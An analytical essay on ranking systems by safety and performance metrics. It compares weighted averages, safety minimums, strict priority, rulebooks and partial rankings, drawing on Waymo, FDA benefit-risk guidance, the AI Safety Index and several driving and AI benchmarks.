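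Many of the criteria rely on detailed measurement. In one set of tests, Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in conflicts caused by other road users. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score. For overall crash risk, the company predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with a rate for human drivers. For pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, its experts also review notable events from all the tests together and make a qualitative assessment.

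Waymo sets or reconfirms a target for each criterion before every round of evaluation, but has no formula for combining the results. Favarò and colleagues say that a fully quantitative total is "not currently achievable" when risks come from so many different sources. No criterion automatically takes priority, and missing one target rarely blocks a release by itself, although single events have done so. New criteria usually begin as background information and become part of the formal review only after Waymo has developed them further.

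The expert in charge of each method writes and presents a report, a committee of senior staff drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets beforehand. At each stage, people inside the company know whom to ask for an explanation.

The board can also approve software with conditions. It can ban driving in dense fog, require a gradual rollout, cap the fleet's total mileage or allow fewer miles in a city where the risks are less certain. The same software may pose an acceptable risk in a small fleet but not in a large one, and a single score for the software can't reflect that difference.

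Waymo's procedure may partly reflect the lack of a good alternative. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated driving, found that the companies struggled to define when a system was safe enough and reported no generally effective solution. Waymo (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready. Favarò and colleagues expect industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks once they have settled which metrics to use. Their argument against combining everything into a number therefore applies to the present and leaves open whether a formula could work later.

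AI companies also leave a lot to judgement when they release models. Five of the nine in the index have published safety frameworks, which describe the risks that call for stronger safeguards. But the Future of Life Institute found that their thresholds are rarely quantitative, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would be enough. It is not always clear who decides, either. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers found no defined decision-making authority at xAI.

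The index recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. The panel itself grades companies without fixed weights, but there is good reason to give companies less discretion, because a company has much more to gain than an outside reviewer from deciding that its own model is safe. Still, the recommendation partly supports the case for formulas, since even these experts prefer a limit that outsiders can check when people have a strong incentive to reach a convenient answer.

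### The FDA's framework

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has explained why it prefers judgement to a single number. American law requires a new drug to be safe and effective. Since any drug can do harm, "safe" means that its benefits outweigh its risks.

FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guidance document for drug companies, describes how the agency assesses a drug's benefits and risks. Reviewers fill in a grid that has no weights or total. It has four rows: the condition, the current treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and ways to manage them. In each row, reviewers write the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the other. They then write an overall conclusion.

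How much each row matters depends on the case. The FDA may accept a serious side effect if patients have no other treatment, but is likely to be stricter about a drug that healthy people take to prevent an illness. It may also accept smaller trials for serious rare diseases, because there are too few patients for large ones. A fixed weight for side effects would be wrong in some of these cases, unless the formula also included the disease, the patients and the alternatives.

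The FDA explained its objections to weighted models in *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013), a draft plan for the framework. It wrote that assigning weights involves "numerous judgments that are at best debatable and at worst arbitrary". It also worried that a complex model would hide those judgements from people trying to understand a decision. Finally, it thought such models were best suited to yes-or-no decisions, whereas many of its own are conditional. For example, it can approve a drug only for the patients most likely to benefit, or require a prominent warning on the label.

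The FDA wants numbers for the benefits and risks, as precise as the evidence allows. It objects only to calculating the final judgement from them.

Supporters of fixed formulas can reasonably call one as short as PDMS transparent. But a drug model can have dozens of assumptions about patients, doses and side effects, and even if every detail is public, most readers may learn less from it than from two pages of clear prose.

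Citeline's *Benefit-Risk Math*, a trade press article, reports that a group of large drug companies had pressed the FDA for over a decade to adopt a quantitative formula. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy (2020) also found many stakeholders interested in quantitative methods.

The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, whose field is the effects of medicines in large populations, objected to a sentence in the draft guidance saying that benefit-risk assessment "inevitably" involves qualitative, subjective judgement (ISPE, 2021). It asked whose judgement this was and why it had to be subjective, pointed out that the FDA had recently used structured quantitative methods itself, and proposed replacing "inevitably" with "often". In the final guidance, the FDA made clear that the judgement is its own but kept "inevitably".

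ISPE recommended several methods, including multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores each option on each criterion and combines the scores with explicit weights. It also suggested stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which repeats the calculation with many sets of weights to see how often each option comes first.

These methods do not always need an exact weight. Suppose that, for every 1,000 patients, a drug prevents 30 strokes and causes 10 serious bleeds. If one bleed is as bad as w strokes, the net benefit equals preventing 30 − 10w strokes, so the drug does more good than harm if w is below 3. People who disagree about whether a bleed is half as bad as a stroke or twice as bad can therefore agree on this drug. If each wrote only that the benefits "outweigh" the risks, they might not notice that their disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion.

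The weights can also come from patients rather than the analyst's opinions. The FDA accepts studies that ask patients which benefits and risks matter most to them and what trade-offs they would make. This weakens the FDA's earlier complaint that weights are arbitrary, although patients can disagree as much as experts do.

The 2023 guidance gives quantitative analysis a larger role than the 2013 plan might suggest. It says extra analyses can help when trade-offs are complex or uncertainties are large, and that specifying them in advance can reduce bias. The results inform the FDA's decision but don't determine it. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether a calculation can ever be the last step in a decision.

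The FDA's reasons apply better to release decisions than to rankings. The agency usually has to decide whether one drug does more good than harm and under what conditions, and it can take a long time to decide. Waymo's board also considers one release at a time. Neither has to rank hundreds of entries, as NAVSIM does, or has shown that its method would treat that many consistently.

### What outsiders can check

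Critics of expert balancing object that it is opaque, since outsiders can read the experts' conclusion but can't reproduce it. Publishing the experts' reasons and evidence makes it somewhat less opaque. For drugs it approves, the FDA publishes its scientific reviews and decision memos. Readers can learn from these whether two experts disagreed about the facts, or agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether the risk was worth taking. New data may settle the first kind of disagreement, but not the second.

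The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence that its reviewers saw, so a company can point out a mistake or an omission. It also publishes the reviewers' comments, which let readers look for uneven treatment that the grades alone would not reveal. For instance, the institute reports that the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence work. A reader may reasonably ask whether the panel held every company to the same standard.

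Waymo's decisions are harder to check. The company has published its criteria, but Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets and the results for any particular release. A separate team examines whether the process is sound, and another reviewer guards against bias, but all of them work for Waymo. Outsiders can study how the cars perform on the road afterwards, which may show whether the decisions turned out well but not whether the board followed its own targets.

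Because the index keeps individual grades confidential, readers can roughly check the last average, but not the domain scores that go into it. They also can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. A domain score of 2.0 could come from four reviewers who all gave a C, or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F. Both panels would produce the same published letter, although the first agrees that the company is mediocre and the second is deeply divided.

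Confidentiality also weakens the claim that outsiders can ask a named person for reasons. The panel's names are public, but the report attributes most comments only to "one reviewer", so a company that wants to dispute a grade doesn't know whom to ask. Reviewers might be less frank if companies could see who had failed them, but the institute could publish the grades without names and say how many people graded each domain. Readers could then recalculate every score and see whether Z.ai's place above Alibaba Cloud depends on a single reviewer. With only seven people on the panel, some readers might guess who gave which grade, but the institute could reduce that risk by publishing only the number of graders and the range of their grades.

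## The case for safety limits first and no forced ranking

Both PDMS and the AI Safety Index let good results elsewhere make up for a serious safety weakness. Supporters of safety limits object to this whether a formula or a panel allows it, and they would rather leave some systems unranked than force them into an order.

### How an average can hide a safety failure

Lonkar proved in 2026 that every weighted average allows "compensatory masking", in which one system scores higher than another despite being worse on the critical metric. The proof starts with any average of two or more sub-scores, each between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1. The critical metric's weight, w, is less than 1 because the other metrics also have some weight.

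1. System X gets 0 on the critical metric and 1 on all the others. Its score is 1 − w.
2. System Y gets the same value, b, on every metric. Its score is b.
3. Since 1 − w is above 0, b can be a number between 0 and 1 − w. X then has the higher score, although Y is better on the critical metric.

A very large weight doesn't prevent this. If w is 0.9, X scores 0.1 and beats a system that gets 0.05 on everything.

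The proof shows only that such pairs exist, and a system that scores 0.05 on everything is unrealistic. But masking also happens with ordinary results. With equal weights for collisions, progress and comfort, planner C from the invented example scores 0.90 and planner A scores 0.88, even though C collides in seven times as many scenes. Gates in driving scores prevent this only within a single scene.

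In Lonkar's view, combined scores can still be used to rank systems once it is clear which ones are feasible, meaning that they meet the limits, but shouldn't be used to determine which ones are feasible.

### Minimums and strict priority

The simplest procedure is to set a minimum for each safety metric and remove every system that falls below it. If the collision-free minimum is 0.95, planner C is removed because it scores 0.93. If progress and comfort are then weighted 3 to 2, B scores (3 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.90) / 5 = 0.87 and A scores 0.80. Without this minimum, C would have come first with 0.91.

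The second stage still needs weights, but here the result doesn't depend on them much. B stays ahead of A as long as the weight on progress is more than a third of the weight on comfort. Nobody has to decide how much progress makes up for a collision, because collisions stop counting once a planner has passed the first stage. This also means B isn't penalised for colliding in 20 more scenes than A. Anyone who objects can count collisions in the second stage too, but then they have to decide how much progress makes up for one.

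Strict priority goes further by ranking systems on the most important metric and using the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. With collisions first, the order is A, B, C. Progress and comfort don't affect this order, and in a large test they rarely would, because two planners seldom collide in exactly the same number of scenes.

### Rulebooks

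Strict priority requires a complete order of importance, and sometimes nobody has a good reason for one. For example, it may be unclear whether crossing a lane marking is worse than passing close to a parked car. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that can leave such questions open. It was developed for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

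Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule can count the time spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The rulebook sets which rules take priority over others, though two rules can have equal rank or no stated relation. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-priority rule less badly.

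Censi and colleagues give the example of a car with an obstacle in its lane. It can stay blocked behind the obstacle, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary by a shorter or a longer path. Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance (the distance to the obstacle) fall between them, and neither has priority over the other. Staying blocked comes last, and the shorter path across the boundary beats the longer one, but squeezing past is neither better nor worse than crossing the boundary. If someone later puts lane keeping above clearance, squeezing past comes first. If they do the reverse, it comes third.

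Rulebooks have no minimum that an outcome must meet. A car that can't avoid a crash still has to do something, so the method picks the least bad option. Someone deciding whether to release software, however, can reject every candidate, as in the driver-monitoring case, where none of the six models was eligible.

The method includes more familiar methods as special cases. If all the rules are ranked in a single order, with no ties, the result is strict priority. Designers can also combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes ordinary weighted scoring as the case in which every rule has equal rank.

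In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) built a driving benchmark on a rulebook of 19 rules. The rules could have more than 10³⁵ priority orders, so the researchers sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. They then compared the rulebook with people's choices between pairs of paths in 92 driving situations. The rulebook agreed with people 80.9 per cent of the time, while two statistical models fitted to such choices agreed 79.1 and 82.3 per cent of the time. The typical participant agreed with the majority only about 84 per cent of the time, so there was little room to do better.

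This is good evidence that a sensible order of priorities can match human judgement without any fitted weights. But Chang and colleagues had to leave out progress and comfort because of limitations in the data, so the test provides little evidence about whether people would give safety strict priority over progress.

It also showed that one order doesn't suit every situation. When several pedestrians walked close to the car, the rulebook ranked swerving to keep a distance higher, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Letting the order of the lower groups vary between situations raised agreement to about 86 per cent. The wording of the rules also mattered, as 69 of the rulebook's choices changed when the researchers checked whether the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, was on the correct side of the road.

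For some purposes Chang and colleagues still reduce the result to one number. They give each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, and add up the weights of the broken rules. In a four-rule example the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds more to the total than breaking the other three together. A weighted sum can therefore preserve strict priority if each rule is simply kept or broken. Lonkar's proof doesn't apply to this case, because it needs sub-scores that can take values between 0 and 1. But the number doesn't reflect how badly a planner broke each rule, and averaging over many scenes produces values between 0 and 1 again.

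### Leaving some pairs unordered

A partial ranking orders two systems only where the evidence supports it. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) uses dominance to compare three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training, on speed and final performance across eight test problems. If one optimizer is faster on a problem and another reaches better final performance, the two stay unordered.

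This gives eight rankings, some partial. Rodemann and Blocher don't merge them into one, partly because of a known impossibility result about combining rankings. Instead, they calculate how typical each ranking is of the whole set, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most typical scored 0.65 and put all three optimizers in order, so a method that allows partial rankings can still produce a complete one. The least typical scored 0.29 and came from an older kind of network trained on *War and Peace*, where the most basic optimizer beat both improved versions. An average over the eight problems would have hidden that exception.

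The same approach works for the AI Safety Index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade than all six other companies in all six domains, so no choice of domain weights could move another company into the top three. The order is less secure further down. Meta's overall score is 1.32 and Z.ai's is 0.88, but Z.ai has the better grade for current harms, so a partial ranking would leave the two unordered.

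Dominance does not rank any of planners A, B and C above another. A safety minimum of 0.95 would pass A and B and fail C. Of the two that pass, B makes more progress, while A has fewer collisions and a smoother ride. These findings are less than a full ranking, but they all follow from the results and the stated minimum.

### Balanced systems that no average selects

Another weakness of weighted averages is that some balanced systems can never come first, whatever the weights. Suppose three systems score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two metrics. If the first metric has weight w and the second 1 − w, their averages are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third system never comes first.

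Yet many people would choose this system, because each of the others scores 0 on one metric. It isn't dominated either. Ranking systems by their worst result puts it first, with 0.45 against 0 for both of the others. Requiring at least 0.4 on both metrics would also select it, because the other two would be excluded.

Ranking by the worst result doesn't necessarily favour safety, though. The worst sub-scores of planners A, B and C are 0.70, 0.85 and 0.80, so A comes last because of its slow progress, even though it has the fewest collisions. The method ranks 0.70 for progress below 0.93 for collisions, which makes sense only if the two scales are comparable. Under the stricter collision scale described earlier, C's worst result drops to 0.3, and A and B tie at 0.70.

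### Who bears the remaining harm

A total can also hide who gets hurt. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that self-driving cars replace all human drivers in the United States and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the victims are children on marked school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, doesn't expect this to happen. He uses the case to argue that a lower total is necessary but not enough.

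In a less extreme version, robotaxi passengers face no risk of death while the risk to pedestrians triples. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, so the new total would be roughly 22,600, still far below 40,000. People who can't afford robotaxis would face much more risk so that others could face less.

Koopman rejects weighting altogether, even if designers give pedestrian deaths a higher weight. He argues that any set of weights lets the safety of one group outweigh that of another. He instead proposes separate limits, all of which a vehicle must meet. It should be no more dangerous overall than comparable human-driven cars, should not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group, and should obey the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to. Once it meets all the limits, nobody should hold it back for being imperfect. Koopman takes this idea from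 the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing".

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) also describes the opposing view. A RAND report by Kalra and Groves popularised the idea of releasing self-driving cars once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, because more people would die during the wait for something better.

That is a serious objection. In Koopman's imagined case, keeping human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, and the people who would die have as much claim to protection as the children. Much of his argument is about what the public will accept rather than what is right. He admits that meeting the other limits may save fewer lives at first. His case is strongest where the harm has a fixable cause. A company that knows its cars run red lights near schools should repair them, even if the cars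 reduce total deaths.

A formula can include a gate for each group, so the example isn't an argument against formulas in general. It does show that the results need to be broken down by group before anyone can apply such a gate.

### How much depends on the limit

Limits avoid the need to set an exchange rate between safety and performance, but somebody still has to choose them. In the three-planner example, all three planners pass a collision-free minimum of 0.90, and C comes first on progress and comfort. At 0.95, B comes first, and at 0.98, only A passes. Each planner can come first under a limit that sounds reasonable, so the choice of limit matters as much here as a choice of weights would.

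*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives a similar example. A car is driving at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If it keeps going, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting someone. Slowing gently raises the chance to 1 per cent, because some pedestrians think the car is giving way, but makes any impact less severe. Braking hard or moving a metre out of the lane removes the risk.

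If a 0.1 per cent risk is acceptable, keeping going is best. Under a stricter limit, the car should move over if leaving the lane by a metre is acceptable, and brake hard if it isn't. If the limit is instead 14 metres per second for the speed of the worst possible impact, and the car must stay in its lane, slowing gently is best, even though it makes a collision ten times as likely. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best under every measure of risk and every limit.

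Supporters of limits mostly accept this and argue about who should choose. Lonkar leaves the choice to the people responsible for each application. Koopman wants everyone affected to have a say. Censi and colleagues think public regulation should settle the priorities concerning safety and liability, because engineers shouldn't make such choices alone.

### Close calls and noisy tests

A limit treats nearly identical systems very differently. In 1,000 scenes, a planner with 50 collisions meets a minimum collision-free rate of 0.95 and may win, while one with 51 is excluded. The limit also counts planners with 10 and 50 collisions as equally safe.

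Chance makes this worse. If a planner's true collision rate is 4.5 per cent and the limit is 5 per cent, it would still fail a test of 1,000 independent scenes about one time in five. A planner slightly over the limit would also often pass.

Lonkar would fix this by comparing the limit with an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. At 95 per cent confidence, a planner could then have at most 38 collisions in 1,000 scenes and still meet the 5 per cent limit. B passes with 30. Dangerous planners are much less likely to pass under this rule, but more safe ones fail, and a single collision, now the 39th, still decides the result.

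Strict limits also require large tests. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error. If the system must meet five such limits with 95 per cent confidence overall, one standard method requires 99 per cent confidence for each, which takes about 4,600 cases. Related cases, such as scenes from the same drive, provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

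Limits on deaths are the hardest to check. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles. By the same kind of calculation, a fleet would have to drive some 220 million miles without a death before anyone could show that it does no worse. A separate limit for children or pedestrians would take even longer to check, because each group accounts for only some of the deaths. No one can therefore show before release that a new system meets Koopman's most important limits. Until the fleet has driven enough miles, regulators have to rely on more frequent events, such as injuries, near misses and red-light violations.

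Strict priority also lets a tiny difference in safety outweigh a large difference in progress. A planner that collides in 9 scenes out of 1,000 would rank above A, which collides in 10, even if it covered only a tenth of the distance. Treating safety differences of up to 0.01 as ties and letting progress break them would fix this case, but it can produce a circle, in which one planner ranks above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

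| Planner | Collision-free share | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.990 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.982 | 0.80 |
| R | 0.974 | 0.90 |

Q beats P and R beats Q on progress, but P beats R on safety because their safety scores differ by 0.016. Each planner loses to another, so none comes first.

Wongpiromsarn avoids such circular rankings by giving each rule a fixed threshold. Risks below the threshold count as zero, so they tie and the next rule decides. Above it, smaller risks still rank higher. This combines a minimum standard with strict priority and stops designers from sacrificing everything else for a tiny gain in safety. But it brings back the difficulty of choosing the threshold.

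### When somebody has to choose

A regulator licensing self-driving cars can approve both A and B without ranking them. But a city buying one fleet has to choose between them, and a report that they are incomparable doesn't help it choose. The nuTonomy developers faced the same problem, since a car can follow only one path. They added priorities to the rulebook until every pair of outcomes had an order.

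Supporters of partial rankings can answer that the buyer should make this last choice. A city with crowded pavements may prefer A's lower collision rate, while a haulage company on quiet motorways may care more about B's progress. A published full ranking would put A and B in the same order for both buyers. But to choose for themselves, buyers need the separate results and enough expertise to weigh them.

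A partial ranking works less well for a contest. With hundreds of entries and nine sub-scores, few planners are likely to match or beat another on all nine, so most of the field could be left unordered. Organisers who want a single winner will need weights or a strict order of priorities, even if they first remove every planner that fails a safety minimum.

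## Do the weights mean anything, and does the ranking survive a change in them?

Organisers who pick a winner by weighted average must give each metric a weight. A weight is an exchange rate between sub-scores, so readers can't interpret it without knowing the scale of each. A weight of 0.5 on collisions doesn't by itself mean that collisions make up half of what matters, though most people would read it that way.

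Suppose collisions, progress and comfort have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and planners A, B and C have their original sub-scores. One more percentage point of collision-free scenes raises the total score as much as about 1.7 points of progress (0.5 / 0.3). On the stricter collision scale described earlier, which makes every gap in collisions ten times as wide, it raises the score as much as about 17 points of progress. The stricter scale changes the order from B, C, A to A, B, C, even though the weights and the planners' driving stay the same.

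### Asking for weights with the range in view

Decision analysts deal with this through swing weighting, which asks people to value specific improvements instead of rating how important each metric is in general.

The person setting the weights starts with an imaginary planner that is as bad as the worst candidate on every metric. If the candidates are A, B and C, this planner scores 0.93 on collisions, 0.70 on progress and 0.80 on comfort. She then picks the metric she would most like to raise to the best level any candidate reached. Suppose she picks collisions, where going from 0.93 to 0.99 avoids 60 collisions in 1,000 scenes. She gives that swing 100 points and rates the other swings against it, giving 60 points to progress (0.70 to 0.98) and 40 to comfort (0.80 to 0.95). Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

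These are the same numbers as before, but they apply to sub-scores that run from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best. On that scale, one point of collision-free scenes is worth about 7.8 points of progress.

A low swing weight doesn't mean a metric is unimportant. If every candidate had a collision-free share between 0.989 and 0.990, the same person could reasonably give collisions a very small weight, because her choice between candidates would avoid at most one collision in 1,000 scenes. "How important is safety?" is a poor question for setting weights, since she would answer it the same way in both cases.

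The swing question can also show that someone doesn't know how much gain on one measure would make up for a loss on another. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, argue that no single notion of safety can capture whether people stay in control of a robot. They propose seven separate dimensions, including whether the robot uses functions it has no permission to use, how quickly a person can override it, and how complete its records are. To weight such measures, someone would have to say, for example, how many seconds of faster override would make up for one entry into a forbidden area. Someone who can't say would be inventing a weight, and would do better to set a minimum standard for each dimension or leave some robots unranked.

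### Stated weights and actual influence

Even carefully chosen weights can give a metric more or less influence than intended. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli showed this in 2013 for six composite indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They measured how much of the variation in the total score each component explained by itself, and in many cases this share differed greatly from the component's stated importance. A component barely affects the ranking if everyone scores about the same on it. If it is correlated with other components, it also explains some of the variation they cause. Because of these correlations, there was often no choice of weights that would have produced the stated importance.

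Recent AI benchmarks show the same thing. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) had seven language models run a simulated online clothes shop. Its score gives business results a weight of 0.7, reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) 0.2, and continuity (whether the model kept attending to the shop) 0.1. All seven models scored 1.000 for continuity, so it had no effect on their order. The best model scored 0.700 overall and the worst 0.387, and business results account for 87 per cent of that gap.

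A component can even have less influence than another with a smaller weight. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested whether eight language models report expert opinion when asked for it and give a view of their own when asked for that. Their formula combines three main components:

| Component | Weight | Rank correlation with the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Change in how much of the answer expresses a stance | 0.5 | 0.91 |
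| Change in the answer's overall meaning | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Change in the use of phrases such as "I think" | 0.2 | 0.86 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean a component alone ranks the models in the same order as the final score. The component for change in meaning has the second-largest weight but by far the least influence, partly because the models' scores on it range only from 0.80 to 1.00. Their scores for phrases such as "I think" range from 0.44 to 1.00.

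In some formulas, the exchange rate between two scores depends on the scores themselves. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether driving models follow a passenger's instructions. It combines three instruction-following scores by averaging their square roots and squaring the result. The three scores enter the formula equally, but a small gain on a score of 4 raises the combined score four times as much as the same gain on a score of 64, so models are rewarded most for improving where they are weakest.

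### Three planners, three winners

The three planners can each come first under weights that sound reasonable. The sub-scores here are the original ones.

| Weights for collisions, progress, comfort | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.895 | 0.920 | 0.919 | B |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.927 | 0.932 | C |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.957 | 0.951 | 0.922 | A |

The second row gives collisions more weight than the first, yet the winner is now C, the planner with the most collisions. The extra 0.1 came from the weight on comfort. C trails B by 0.04 on collisions and by 0.10 on comfort, so relative to B it loses 0.004 from the higher collision weight and gains 0.010 from the lower comfort weight. A designer who claims to have put more weight on safety should therefore also say which metric's weight they reduced.

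B's lead in the first row is so small that moving 0.005 of weight from comfort to progress would put C first, and most people could not say whether they would weight progress at 0.300 or 0.305.

Another option is to try every possible set of weights and count how often each planner wins, as in the acceptability analysis that ISPE recommended to the FDA. If all combinations of weights count equally, C comes first in 43 per cent of them, A in 34 per cent and B in 23 per cent. Nobody has to choose the weights, but somebody still has to choose the scale for the sub-scores, and here that choice decides which planner wins most often. If each scale instead runs from the worst planner's result to the best planner's, A comes first in 62 per cent of the combinations, B in 21 per cent and C in 17 per cent.

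B never comes last on either scale, because any weights that favour progress enough to put C above B also put B above A. Dominance allowed all six orders of the three planners, but weighted averages rule out the two with B last.

### How a bad planner can change the winner

Designers often scale each metric from the worst system in the comparison to the best, because doing so spreads out the results and needs no outside reference. With this scaling and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A ranks first with 0.70, followed by B with 0.63 and C with 0.30.

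Now a fourth planner, D, enters the contest. It has a collision-free share of 0.50, progress of 0.60 and comfort of 0.50, so each of the other three dominates it and nobody would choose it. But D sets a new zero for every metric:

| Planner | Sub-scores without D | Score | Sub-scores with D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00, 0.26, 1.00 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.67, 0.54, 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.96, 0.66, 0.89 | 0.85 |
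| C | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.88, 1.00, 0.67 | 0.87 |
| D | – | – | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 |

D comes last, as it should, but the order of the others reverses from A, B, C to C, B, A, an effect called rank reversal. D widens the range of collision results from 0.06 to 0.49 but the range of progress only from 0.28 to 0.38, so differences in collisions among A, B and C now count for less. One point of collision-free scenes was worth 7.8 points of progress before D was added and is worth 1.3 afterwards.

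Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses this kind of scaling in a composite score of models' capability, not their safety. It sets the worst result on each benchmark to 0 and the best to 1, then averages the benchmarks within each group.

The published results are enough to test for rank reversal. Applying the formula to the eleven general benchmarks in the results table puts Llama 3.3 70B ahead of Llama 3.1 405B, by 0.473 to 0.472. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the table, the 405B model leads by 0.401 to 0.398. Neither lead is large enough to matter, but the order of two models shouldn't depend on whether the lab also tested a much weaker one.

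The reversal among the planners happened because the weights stayed the same after D's arrival changed what they meant. Swing weighting would have prevented it, as long as somebody asked the questions again when D arrived. The collision swing would now run from 0.50 to 0.99, which avoids 490 collisions in 1,000 scenes instead of 60, so it should get far more points. A person whose exchange rates hadn't changed would give weights of about 0.80, 0.08 and 0.12. A, B and C would then score 0.94, 0.93 and 0.86, in the same order as before.

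A simpler remedy is to fix the scales. You et al. point out that a system's score in their benchmark depends only on its own results, so adding other systems doesn't change it. PDMS also has this property, because its pass marks and reference planner stay the same whichever planners are scored.

A fixed scale can be based on measured results instead of theoretical limits. Raghuvanshi and colleagues scale business results against those of simple scripted shopkeepers, where 0 is the result of one that attends but never acts and 1 is the result of the best of them. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI models take part in online psychology experiments and scored their accuracy against the average and spread of human participants' accuracy. Adding a new model to either benchmark doesn't change the old scores.

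Liu and Ren scaled one of their components using a ceiling set from the models they tested. They call this a design flaw and recommend a constant ceiling for the next version. It did little harm in their case, because the ranking stayed the same when the ceiling was set from those models in a different way.

Fixing a scale prevents rank reversal, so on the original scales B beats C by 0.001 whether or not D is included. It doesn't settle whether a gain of 1.7 points in progress should offset a loss of one point in collision-free scenes, which is still a matter of judgement.

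### Letting the metrics vote

A designer can avoid units by using only each metric's ranking of the systems. Under pairwise majority, one system beats another if it is ahead on more metrics. A beats B and C, and B beats C, because the winner of each pair is ahead on collisions and comfort, though behind on progress.

This discards the size of every difference. A would still beat B if its comfort score were only 0.001 higher than B's. The number of metrics for each quality also acts as a hidden weight, so splitting progress into three metrics that agree would put B ahead of A.

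Majority voting can also fail to produce an order at all. Condorcet described the problem in 1785, and Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found it in HELM MMLU, a set of results for language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, they compared three models on accuracy, speed and length of output, with shorter output counting as better:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
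|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length, so the three form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Ranking by average position avoids circles but allows rank reversal, in which adding a model changes the order of the others. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models on average position across the three metrics. The researchers then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude dropped a place on speed. Claude fell to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding one model reversed the order of others in 44 of the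 57 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule of this kind can avoid every such problem. His theorem applies when there are at least three systems and two metrics, and the rule turns the metrics' rankings into one overall ranking without circles. No rule can then meet all four of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every metric puts X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
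- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each metric orders those two.
- No single metric always gets its way whenever it separates two systems.

Majority voting gives circular results for some combinations of metric rankings, and average position breaks the third condition. Strict priority breaks the fourth, because the top metric decides the order of any two planners that differ on it. Arrow called a voter with that power a dictator. Such power is a serious objection in an election, but a designer may want collisions to have it.

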